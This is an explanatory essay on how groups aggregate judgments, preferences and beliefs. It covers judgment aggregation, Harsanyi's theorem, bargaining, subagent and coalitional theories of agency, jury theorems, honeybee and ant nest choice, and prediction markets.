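If the three workers vote on the three premises, they will give up their pay rise even though all three workers oppose doing so. The procedure also requires them to agree on what the premises are, and people often don't. Someone who is sure that the company can't afford the guard may treat that as the starting point and revise her other opinions to fit.

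A more general method is to vote on the questions in a fixed order, skipping any whose answer already follows from earlier ones. This always keeps the court's judgments consistent, but the order can affect the outcome more than the judges' views do.

| Order of questions | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | Yes | Yes | Yes (follows) |
| Liability, contract, breach | Yes | No (follows) | No |
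| Liability, breach, contract | No (follows) | Yes | No |

A group can also require more than a simple majority. With k questions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the members guarantees consistency. For example, if more than two-thirds of the members accept each of three propositions, then fewer than a third reject each one. There are therefore fewer rejections in total than members, so at least one member accepts all three. Because her judgments are consistent, the group's are too.

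But three judges with three questions would have to be unanimous, so the court in the example would decide nothing. A high threshold can also keep a court from accepting a conclusion that clearly follows from its own findings. If eight of ten judges find a contract, eight find a breach and six find both, the court accepts each premise but can't accept liability. It could accept liability anyway, but only by giving up systematicity. List and Pettit think that in most situations a group that needed this much agreement couldn't get anything done.

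Some groups never face the problem because their members' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be arranged in one order, such as from cheap to expensive, and each member likes options less the further they are from her favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when an odd number of people have such preferences. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which has as many other voters' favourites on one side as on the other.

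List (2002) proved a similar result for judgments in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. It applies if the members can line up so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side and those who answer no are all on the other. The three judges can't line up this way. But if Judge 2 changes his mind about the breach and now rejects everything, the order Judge 2, Judge 1, Judge 3 works, and the majority view is the same as Judge 1's: a valid contract, no breach and no liability.

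The drawback is that a group can't require its members' opinions to fit this pattern, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to it. Moen, in *Collectivizing Public Reason*, also favours deliberation, partly because it encourages members to share what they know.

Finally, a group can give up treating its members equally. In the simplest case one person decides everything, and the group is consistent if she is. A less drastic option is to give each issue to a specialist. Suppose the company lets Worker 1 judge the danger, Worker 3 the guard and Worker 2 the loss. All the specialists answer yes, and the workers give up the rise even though none of them wanted to. If Worker 2 judges the danger, Worker 1 the guard and Worker 3 the loss, all the answers are no. Delegation therefore depends on choosing the right specialists,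 and it ignores what the other members know about each issue. It also works only for logically independent issues, because otherwise the specialists could contradict one another. List and Pettit suggest that company directors often have a limited version of this authority, which lets them keep the company's positions coherent but leaves shareholders free to revolt.

### Gaining by misreporting

These procedures assume that members report their views honestly. Judge 1 believes that there was a valid contract but that the defendant isn't liable. Under the premise-based procedure, the court finds him liable if she votes honestly. If she says the contract was invalid, only Judge 3 still supports its validity, and the court finds him not liable. So if she cares mainly about the verdict, she gains by lying about a premise. She would have no reason to lie if the court voted only on liability, though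 a judge who cared mainly about the court's reasons might.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that elections have the same weakness. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may submit any ranking, every such rule except dictatorship sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their ranking.

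Suppose, for example, that three partners use the Borda count to rank four plans, giving 3 points to their first choice and 2, 1 and 0 to the rest in order. Two of them put B first and A second, and the third puts A first and B second. B wins by 8 points to 7. But if the third partner pretends that B is his last choice, B drops to 6 and A wins. Each partner still ranks A and B in the same order as before, so the example also shows that the Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition.

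The three voting rules in the pollution simulation are all incentive-compatible, but for different reasons. Median voting relies on single-peaked preferences, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule on payments, and the random dictator rule on chance.

### Groups as agents in their own right

A group can't avoid the discursive dilemma by deciding one question at a time. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member would pay for defence by cutting other spending, another would cut defence to pay for other things, and the third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget adds up, but majority voting would commit the party to spending more on both without raising taxes.

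Pettit argues that the party can't accept this, because its policies would no longer serve any single purpose and voters would ridicule it. It can occasionally reverse an earlier vote, but it would also lose credibility if it always did so. It will often have to let its past decisions settle the new question, which here means refusing the extra spending that two of its three members want. Unless its members' views happen to line up, a group that keeps its judgments complete and consistent over time must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

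This is the basis of List and Pettit's theory of group agents. For Pettit, something is an agent if, within reasonable limits, it forms beliefs and goals, revises them when reason requires it and acts on them. A group that follows the majority on each question can fail this test badly, but one that corrects its contradictions can pass it, and its views are then distinct from its members' views. Pettit doesn't claim that such a group is conscious. He accepts that it has no perception or memory of its own, that it usually has views only on matters related to its purpose, and that it couldn't exist without its members.

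The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that only individuals have attitudes. On his view, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is just to say that all or most workers are. Pettit replies with the example of the company that gives up its pay rise. Its decision can't be a summary of its members' views on the sacrifice, because they all oppose it.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts an objection from Manuel Velasquez that is harder to answer with an example. Velasquez argues that beliefs and intentions exist only in conscious minds, so a corporation can have them only in an "as-if" sense. Pettit replies that what matters is how a system works, and that the biological material of a brain isn't inherently mental either. List adds that social science treats firms, courts and states as agents with goals, and couldn't otherwise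 make sense of what they do. Neither reply will persuade someone who thinks belief requires consciousness.

Pettit's answer to Quinton is convincing, but it proves less than it may seem to, because anyone who knows how the three workers voted on the premises and which procedure they use can work out the company's decision. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes a similar point: a group may often have to believe what few of its members believe, but facts about the members might still predict what the group believes. The better case for treating the party as an agent is practical. A journalist who doesn't know how its members voted can still predict its September position from its announcements in March and June.

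Such predictions become less reliable when members vote strategically. If Judges 1 and 2 both lie to get the verdict they want, the court will declare that there was no contract and no breach, although most of its judges believe there was a contract and most believe there was a breach. Moen argues that strategic behaviour can lead groups to form false beliefs in this way, and that treating them as agents then doesn't help explain or predict what they do.

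Many real organizations also fall short of the consistency the theory requires. The essay *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* describes departments that reach their own conclusions by different methods, and organizations that knowingly pursue policies that undercut each other. But individual people contradict themselves too. Rovane (2014), who thinks List and Pettit concede too much to individualism, argues that rational unity always takes effort and will, and can exist in a group, in a whole human life or in only part of a person.

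## Merging different goals and beliefs into one objective

Arrow's theorem ignores how strongly members prefer one option to another. A group that can use this information can merge its members' goals into a single objective, and the economist John Harsanyi worked out in 1955 what that objective has to look like. He assumed that each member ranks lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results but known probabilities, by expected utility, and that the group does the same. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. The group's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

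U_group(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The indifference assumption means the group's score for a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the group's score is the average of its scores for them. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus perhaps a constant, always averages in this way.

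The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and utility has no natural unit. If Alice doubles all her utilities, she doubles her influence unless the group halves her weight. Someone therefore has to decide how to compare Alice's gains with Bob's, a comparison Arrow thought meaningless.

### What a weighted sum can't express

The AI researcher Richard Ngo illustrates the limits of Harsanyi's formula with a cake. Alice and Bob want to merge into one agent, and each has a utility proportional to the amount of cake he or she gets. The merged agent gives the whole cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets what, so the smallest bribe could decide how the cake is divided. The merged agent can't prefer tossing a coin either, because a toss between two outcomes never has a higher expected utility than the better of them.

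One reply is that few people value cake this way. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use an example in which a person values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. With equal weights, sharing the cake scores 40 and giving it all to one person scores 30. Sharing is best unless one person has more than two-thirds of the weight. And if Alice's utility is proportional to cake, she should be willing to trade any amount of it for an even chance of slightly more than twice as much.

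Ngo's other worry is harder to answer. Someone has to ask Alice and Bob for their utilities, and both can lie. For example, if the merged agent gives the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, each of them has a reason to understate the cost. Once Bob learns that he will never get any cake, he also has good reason to break the agreement.

### When members disagree about the facts

Everybody accepts the probabilities in Harsanyi's lotteries, but members of real groups often want the same things and disagree about how to get them. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem this causes with two gentlemen who may fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to being killed. If each is 85% sure that he will win, he expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel, so both prefer to fight.

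A group that always follows its members' unanimous preferences must favour the duel. But if it adds their utilities with equal weights, the total is −4 whoever wins, so no belief about the result could justify fighting. Fighting can score higher than not fighting only if the group gives one man more than five-sixths of the weight and largely accepts his view of who will win.

This tendency to defer to one member is general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that derive their beliefs only from members' beliefs and their values only from members' values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option if another would be better for some member and worse for none, as each member judges it. Only a procedure that takes its beliefs from a single member can guarantee that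 these conditions are met. Mongin (1995) reached similar dictatorial conclusions from Leonard Savage's axioms, the standard theory of choice for people who have only subjective probabilities. Pivato's lecture slides state that Harsanyi's theorem is false in that setting unless everyone has the same beliefs.

Most solutions drop the requirement that the group follow every unanimous preference. The duellists agree only because their opposite tastes and opposite beliefs cancel out, which Mongin called spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues require the group to respect its members' agreement only when they also agree on the relevant probabilities. The group can then use a weighted combination of its members' utilities and a weighted combination of their beliefs. With equal weights, it gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and scores the duel at −2 on average. Gilboa and colleagues conclude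 only that society shouldn't treat the men's agreement as a reason for the duel, not that the duel mustn't take place.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes another approach, which respects unanimity when members share the relevant tastes. This approach also leads to a weighted sum of utilities, but the group can hold a range of probabilities, each a weighted average of members' beliefs.

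Agreement on probabilities can mislead too. Suppose Alice and Bob each secretly look at a different playing card and then consider a bet that the colours match. Each thinks the chance is 50%, though their combined information would give the answer. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance" and points out that the restricted condition would still require the group to follow their shared preference.

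Averaging beliefs also causes trouble when new information arrives. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the duel three possible states: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man gives these states probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. The averages are 50%, 10% and 40%. Then everyone learns that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. If the group updates its averaged beliefs by Bayes' rule, its probability that the first man is stronger rises to 83%. If the men update first and the group averages their new beliefs, the probability is 72%. In Dietrich's version, where the second man doesn't mind dying, the difference between 83% and 72% decides whether the group favours the duel.

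A geometric average avoids this problem. For two members, the group multiplies their probabilities for each state, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The first man thinks he is 17 times as likely as his opponent to be the stronger one, and the second thinks the two are equally likely to be. Ruling out the weapon changes neither ratio, so the group's ratio also stays at √17, or about 4 to 1. Dietrich proves that, given a minimal form of the unanimity condition and some technical assumptions, a group can stay fully Bayesian only by combining values linearly and beliefs geometrically. However, any member with influence over the group's beliefs can then veto a possibility by giving it a probability of zero.

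### Letting influence follow good predictions

Critch and Russell keep the unanimity condition and give up fixed weights instead. They ask what policy members would choose for a shared agent if each judged the policy by his or her own beliefs. An efficient policy is one that no alternative could improve for one member without making it worse for another. They prove that under such a policy the members' weights shift as evidence comes in:

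current weight of a member ∝ starting weight × probability the member gave to what the agent has observed

Suppose Alice and Bob will receive one cake today and another tomorrow, and a robot will divide each cake after seeing its colour. Alice thinks that each cake has an 80% chance of being red and a 20% chance of being green, independently of the other. Bob believes the reverse. They start with equal weights, value cake at 0, 20 and 30 as before, and add their values for the two days.

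If the first cake is red, the weights become 80% for Alice and 20% for Bob. Alice now has more than two-thirds, so the robot gives her the whole cake. If the second cake is also red, the ratio becomes 0.64 to 0.04, which gives Alice 94% of the weight. If the second is green, the weights are equal again and the two share it.

| Colours | Alice's weight on day 2 | First cake | Second cake | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
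|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 94% | Alice | Alice | 60 | 0 |
| Red, green | 50% | Alice | Shared | 50 | 20 |
| Green, red | 50% | Bob | Shared | 20 | 50 |
| Green, green | 6% | Bob | Bob | 0 | 60 |

Alice expects 49.6 by her own probabilities (0.64 × 60 + 0.16 × 50 + 0.16 × 20), and Bob expects the same by his. Sharing both cakes would give each 40. Betting each day's cake only on that day's colour would give each an expected 48, so both gain by carrying the first day's result forward. In the original example, which has one cake and beliefs of 90%, Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can match the bet.

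The robot in this example still acts like a single agent, but one that is unsure whether it lives in Alice's world, with Alice's goals, or in Bob's world, with Bob's goals. The weights are its probabilities for the two worlds, and it updates them by Bayes' rule. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, no observation can favour either of them, so the weights stay fixed and the robot's objective reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

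The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If sharing their evidence would lead them to agree, they would have no reason to bet. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, doubt that such bets are real improvements, because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. They count a change as an improvement only if some single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. A bet on one cake fails this test because Alice prefers betting to sharing only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if it is below one-third.

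Critch and Russell acknowledge that the benefits of the agreement also depend on members still honouring it once it has settled their bets. After two red cakes, for example, Bob has 6% of the weight and might decide to build his own robot.

### Bargaining over the terms

None of these results fixes the starting weights. Bargaining theory offers a way to choose terms without first deciding how to compare Alice's utility with Bob's. In the solution that John Nash proposed in 1950, the members pick the outcome with the highest product of their gains over what each would get without a deal:

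(U_Alice − d_Alice) × (U_Bob − d_Bob)

Here d stands for a person's utility if the talks fail. In Ngo's cake example, utility is proportional to cake. If both people get nothing without a deal and Alice's share is x, the product is x(1 − x), which is highest when each gets half. The weighted sum could never be highest at this division alone. Doubling all of Alice's utilities would double every product and leave the division unchanged. But if she could take a fifth of the cake without Bob's consent, the product would become (x − 0.2)(1 − x), and her share would rise to 60%. The Nash solution therefore gives more to people with better outside options, which may be realistic but isn't obviously fair.

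A group that ranks lotteries by this product violates the independence axiom, one of the axioms behind expected utility. The axiom requires that if A is at least as good as B, replacing B with A in any lottery can't make the lottery worse, so a toss between two equally good outcomes must be as good as either. Giving the whole cake to Alice has a product of 1 × 0 = 0, and so does giving it to Bob, but a fair toss between them gives each an expected share of one half, for a product of 0.25.

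The standard defence of the axiom is that groups like this can't stick to their plans. Suppose the group is about to give Bob the cake, but trades a crumb for a coin toss instead. If Bob wins the toss, the group is back where it started and would trade another crumb for another toss. A group that obeyed the axiom wouldn't have traded a crumb for the first toss.

Scott Garrabrant, who studies the mathematics of rational agents, rejects the axiom because he thinks rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness by prior agreement, or even by an agreement they would have made. On this view, the group treats the first toss as binding and stops paying. This answers the objection if the group can bind itself, but the person who loses the toss will want another.

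The two approaches conflict less when each extra piece of cake is worth less to its owner than the last. If half a cake is worth 20 and a whole one 30, sharing has a Nash product of 400 and a coin toss only 225, so a group that maximizes the Nash product shares, as does one that maximizes an equally weighted sum. Critch and Russell show that every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of members' expected utilities, each computed with the member's own beliefs. Members with the same beliefs could therefore bargain once over the weights and then act as a single expected-utility maximizer. Ngo objects that real bargainers can't foresee all the choices their agent will face. Weights that divide cake sensibly might give terrible results in a situation nobody considered, so he would have members bargain over how the group will make decisions instead.

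### Committees whose members have vetoes

A simple way to protect every member is to let anyone block a change. John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, once argued that a committee with vetoes can avoid being exploited without having a single objective. He later changed his mind, crediting the AI researcher Nate Soares. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain why in *Why Not Subagents?*, using their own pizza preferences as an example.

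| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share one pizza and occasionally get a chance to swap it for another, which they take only if both prefer the new one. John blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks the reverse. David also blocks a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, and John blocks the reverse. Their joint preferences are incomplete because, as a pair, they don't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni, and they keep whichever they have. Treating the unranked toppings as equally good doesn't work, because anchovy would then have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, but John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

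The committee never trades its way back to where it started, because every swap makes both members better off. Wentworth had viewed financial markets the same way. An outsider can't drain a market's wealth by leading it through a cycle of trades, but the market's final holdings depend on the sequence of trades.

A committee like this can still miss changes that would benefit every member. John could agree not to block mushroom-to-anchovy swaps if David agrees not to block anchovy-to-pepperoni swaps. David might lose if chances for anchovy-to-pepperoni swaps come up much more often, so they decide at random whether each promise takes effect, with odds that keep the overall frequency of anchovy the same. Suppose they would otherwise end up with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 30%. A contract that moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy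 to pepperoni changes these to 30%, 30% and 40%, which raises each member's expected utility by 0.1.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that members will keep making such contracts until no gains remain, and that a utility function can then describe the group's preferences. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that competition puts strong pressure on systems to avoid being drained of resources, but no similar pressure to avoid path-dependent preferences. The other replies that systems with such preferences miss free gains. Wentworth and Lorell use this point to challenge economists who deny that markets act like a single agent, arguing that anyone who arranged the missing contracts could take a share of the profit.

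The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected, in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, that the argument considers only a short-sighted committee. He proposed the Caprice Rule, which forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence would be at least as good by every member's utility function and better by at least one, and allows any other choice. A committee that held a mushroom pizza and knew that anchovy and then pepperoni were on offer would accept both swaps, avoiding the loss while still having no general ranking of mushroom against anchovy. A committee that couldn't see ahead wouldn't know it had missed anything, so it would feel no pressure to change.

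Wentworth replied that members often don't know which trades will come up, so when someone offers them anchovy, they can't tell whether pepperoni will follow. Thornley answered that they can treat the anchovy offer as a lottery with some chance of pepperoni. If they have no preference between that lottery and mushroom, he sees no mistake in either choice. Another commenter thought choosing mushroom was a mistake, because taking anchovy and then switching to pepperoni whenever possible would sometimes turn out better than mushroom, and would otherwise leave the committee with something it doesn't rank below mushroom. The two sides were using different definitions of a bad strategy.

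Wentworth and Lorell show that short-sighted vetoes can be wasteful and that contracts can remove the waste, but this doesn't mean that every rational committee will end up with complete preferences. Their argument assumes that members have the same beliefs about future offers, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets and insurance might help when beliefs differ. Writing contracts also takes resources, and members may hide what they want. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it isn't certain in advance that trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

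### Coalitional agency

Ngo starts from this problem of hidden wants. In what he calls coalitional agency, an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate, using incentive-compatible procedures to act together. He suggests different procedures for beliefs, actions and values.

For beliefs, Ngo proposes a prediction market. Suppose a share pays 1 if the bicycle firm's sales rise next year and 0 otherwise. If the price is 0.4, the group in effect believes there is a 40% chance they will rise. A subagent that thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 0.3 on each share, and its buying pushes up the price. If it is right, it has more money to influence later prices. Ngo takes Critch's result as evidence that bargaining would tend to produce something like this market.

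A market works less well for actions, because a complicated plan succeeds only if many parts of the group follow it. Ngo therefore prefers an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. A subagent that expects its plan to earn 8 won't bid 10, because it would expect to lose by exaggerating.

Values are different, since no later event can show that a value was correct. For values, Ngo favours random-ballot voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each values its own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0. If both value a compromise at 7, they gain by voting for it together, because the lottery between their favourites is worth only 5 to each. But such bargaining also gives subagents a reason to take extreme positions at first to win larger concessions.

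Random-ballot voting is the same as the random-dictator rule, which made simulated countries very poor group agents. The citizens in that simulation didn't bargain, but a coalition will behave just as erratically if its subagents can't find or keep a compromise.

Critics think coalitions like this are unstable. Subagents might draw lots for a leader and then all pursue the leader's objective. Ngo replies that a random leader is usually much worse for everyone than a compromise. He concedes that coalitions can collapse, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but thinks they then tend to lose out to countries that avoid dictatorship. His argument is an analogy from history, and one critic expects AI to reverse the trend by making dictatorships more competitive.

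Another objection is that a successful coalition stops looking like one. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms specialized for floating, stinging, digesting and reproducing, but a casual observer can mistake it for a single jellyfish. On this view, strong selection turns subagents into parts of a machine with one purpose. Ngo accepts that the two kinds of agent become alike as they approach perfect rationality. But he thinks realistic agents are far enough from that limit to still need subagents that can object, for example, that a clever plan seems likely to fail, even if they can't find its flaw.

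Not every agent can consist of further agents, because the division has to stop somewhere. A simple chess program can look ahead and score positions without any subagents. According to Ngo, the division ends with subagents that have very narrow tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second.

The proposal has little mathematics to support it, which is its main weakness. Ngo hopes that bargaining over procedures would often lead to something like his combination of markets, auctions and votes, but he hasn't proved it and calls the work vague and tentative. He agrees with his critics that the proposal needs much more mathematical structure, including an account of which arrangements subagents would settle on and under what conditions.

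### One theory for parts and wholes

Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, asks for a mathematical theory that could fill this gap. It would treat a whole and its parts as the same kind of object, so that the same description works for an employee, a department and a company. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also represent goals and beliefs, and describe conflict between levels. For example, a company may want its employees to be more loyal, or it may gain power at their expense. Kulveit also hopes to define what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts. He compares the state of the subject with the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew many of the patterns but had no common mathematics for them.

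A reviewer of Kulveit's proposal sketched a toy model that shows why a group's choice may not be intentional even when each member's is. Two members each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. A choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best option. If both toss coins, each member's choice can be intentional, because each may believe that the other would exploit any predictable choice. But the pair's joint choice can't be intentional, because it produces the four possible results with equal probability. For any utility function, at least one of those results is at least as good as the average of all four, so the joint coin toss is never the single best option. If both members choose heads or tails instead, the pair's joint choice can be intentional too.

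The simulation of countries voting on pollution partly meets Kulveit's first requirement, since its countries and citizens have utility functions of the same form. But the countries have no goals about their own citizens.

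## Pooling scattered information into one decision

Members who share a goal can still choose badly, because each knows only part of what matters. Condorcet, who described voting cycles, also gave the classic reason to expect a group to know more than its members. His jury theorem of 1785 concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If n members (an odd number) vote independently, and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

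P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Suppose three members vote, and each is independently right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 11 such members, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 members is right only about 2% of the time.

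Equal votes are best only when members are equally reliable. Otherwise, the most accurate rule gives each member's vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and a member who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so a group of such members should overrule the expert only if those who oppose her outnumber those who support her by at least six.

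The theorem depends heavily on members judging independently. Suppose all 101 members copy a single member on half of all questions. The group is then right 60% of the time on those questions and 98% of the time on the rest. Its average is about 79%, and adding members can't raise it above 80%.

The result is worse if each member separately tosses a coin to decide whether to copy him. When he is wrong, half the others repeat his mistake and many of the rest make their own, so about 70% of the votes are wrong and the group almost always follows him. The group is therefore no more accurate than he is, at 60%. With these numbers, a large group voting by majority can usually reach the right answer despite his mistakes only if each member copies him less than a sixth of the time.

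Members can also make the same errors without copying one another. A whole jury may believe a false witness, and copies of one AI model may overlook the same things.

### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

In spring a honeybee colony splits, and the old queen leaves with thousands of workers to find a new home. Most of them never visit a possible site, and most scouts visit only one, as *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective* explains, yet swarms consistently agree on the best site. Their method works like an algorithm:

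1. A scout that finds a hollow tree spends 20 to 40 minutes inspecting it. According to Seeley, she assesses the volume of the cavity, the size and height of its entrance, and its exposure to sun and wind.
2. She returns to the swarm and performs a waggle dance, which tells other scouts where the site is. She dances longer and faster for a better site.
3. She goes back and forth between the site and the swarm, dancing less after each trip until she stops.
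4. Scouts who support one site butt dancers for rival sites and give them a short vibrating "stop signal". A dancer that receives several of these gives up her site.
5. When one site has enough supporters, the quorum, the scouts signal the other bees to warm their bodies to 35°C, and the swarm flies off.

The gradual decline in dancing magnifies differences in quality. Suppose a scout starts with 60 dance circuits for a good site or 30 for a mediocre one, and performs 15 fewer after each trip. The good site gets 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 150 circuits and the mediocre one 30 + 15 = 45, so a twofold difference in the first dance becomes a more than threefold difference in the total. The decline also leads early supporters of a poor site to drop out without anybody persuading them.

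Two equally good sites pose a different problem, since neither gets more dancing than the other. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes a model that tracks the share of scouts committed to each site. For two equal sites, A and B, it reduces to

rate of change of A's share = γu + ρuA − αA − βAB

where A and B are the shares committed to each site and u is the uncommitted share. The four terms are scouts who find A on their own, scouts recruited by dancers, supporters who lose interest and supporters whom B's camp stops.

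If A has 30% of the scouts and B has 20%, recruitment and loss of interest change both camps by the same percentage, so neither affects the 3:2 ratio. Independent discovery adds equally to both camps, which brings the ratio closer to even. But stop signals remove each A supporter at a rate of 0.2β and each B supporter at 0.3β, which raises the ratio in A's favor. If bees stopped dancers indiscriminately, both camps would shrink by the same percentage and the signals wouldn't break the tie.

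In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) looked for this behaviour in real bees by filming 40 dancers in two swarms. Of these dancers, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals from 40 different bees. A sender typically followed a dancer for about three circuits before butting her, and scouts targeted dancers for sites other than their own. Once the swarm had chosen, scouts stopped any bee still dancing, according to Live Science.

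These recordings show who stops whom, but the evidence that real swarms need stop signals to break a tie is indirect. Removing the signals from a living swarm is nearly impossible, as Scientific American points out, so the evidence comes from simulations. The simulated swarms stayed split between two equal nests if the signals were absent or indiscriminate.

### Choosing the size of the quorum

A larger quorum makes a decision slower but more reliable. Suppose supporters arrive one at a time, and each independently has a 60% chance of joining the better of two sites. The first site to reach a quorum of 6 would also have the majority after 11 arrivals, so the accuracy is the same as the jury theorem gives for 11 voters.

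| Quorum | Average number of arrivals before a decision | Chance of choosing the better site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 6 | 9 | 75% |
| 51 | 85 | 98% |

A swarm hanging from a branch before a storm might do well to accept a lower quorum, giving up some accuracy for speed. In a model by Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), the strength of the stop signals also affects this trade-off, and determines how different two sites must be for the swarm to tell them apart reliably.

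Real scouts aren't independent, because dancers send them to particular sites. But a recruit inspects the site before she dances for it, and she can still reject it.

### When one ant does better than a colony

Recruitment helps ant colonies with some choices and hurts them with others. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) offered whole colonies and single ants a choice between two nests. One nest was always dark, which these ants prefer, and the experimenters varied the brightness of the other.

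When the two nests were almost equally dark, colonies chose the darker one more often than lone ants did. Both improved as the difference grew, but lone ants improved faster. Yong (2013) reports in *Madness of Crowds* that in the easiest tests, lone ants chose the darker nest 90% of the time, while colonies never did better than 80%.

Sasaki and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of positive feedback. An ant that likes a site leads a nestmate there, and if the nestmate also likes it, she recruits another. Better sites gain support slightly faster, and repeated recruitment turns this advantage into a clear lead. But if several ants find a bad site early, they can reach a quorum there before support builds for the good one. A lone ant usually visits both sites, and when the difference is obvious she rarely chooses the worse one.

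The explanation fits the later timing experiment, in which colonies were unusually quick when they picked the worse nest. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* reproduces this pattern with simulated members that only accept or reject a site. It also suggests another reason why larger groups do better at hard choices. If two sites score 70 and 72 out of 100, only a member whose standard lies between those scores will accept one and reject the other. If standards are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a single member has a 2% chance of having such a standard, while a group of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one member who does.

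### Prices and prediction markets

A market can pool information among people who never meet. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as knowing which ship is about to sail half empty, so no central planner could collect it all in time. He used tin to illustrate how prices help. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises and users everywhere economize without needing to know which of the two happened.

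A prediction market, such as the one in shares that pay 1 if the bicycle firm's sales rise, applies this idea to a question. In a common design by the economist Robin Hanson, traders buy from a computer program that sets the price by a formula, for example

price = 1 / (1 + e^(−q/100))

where q is the number of these shares it has sold, minus the number of shares sold on the opposite outcome. The price starts at 0.5. A saleswoman who thinks there is a 70% chance that sales will rise can buy 85 shares for 51, which moves the price to 0.7. She expects to collect about 59, a profit of 8. If she went on buying until the price reached 0.8, her expected profit would fall to 5, because every extra share would cost her more than 0.7. If she plans to trade only once, she therefore does best by moving the price to what she believes.

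The next trader starts from that price. If he has independent evidence as strong as hers, the combined odds are (7/3)², or 49 to 9, so he should raise the price to about 0.84. Averaging their separate opinions would leave it at 0.7, because an average doesn't count the second piece of evidence as added support.

There is reasonable evidence that such prices are accurate. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet small sums on elections, with 964 polls from five US presidential campaigns. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that a poll measures opinion on the day and isn't meant as a forecast. When they adjusted polls for the way early leads tend to shrink, the polls did better than the market.

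Prediction markets inside firms may have no poll to be compared with, but their forecasts can be compared with those of experts. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than the experts'. Google's employees were too optimistic about their own company, although the markets' errors generally shrank over time.

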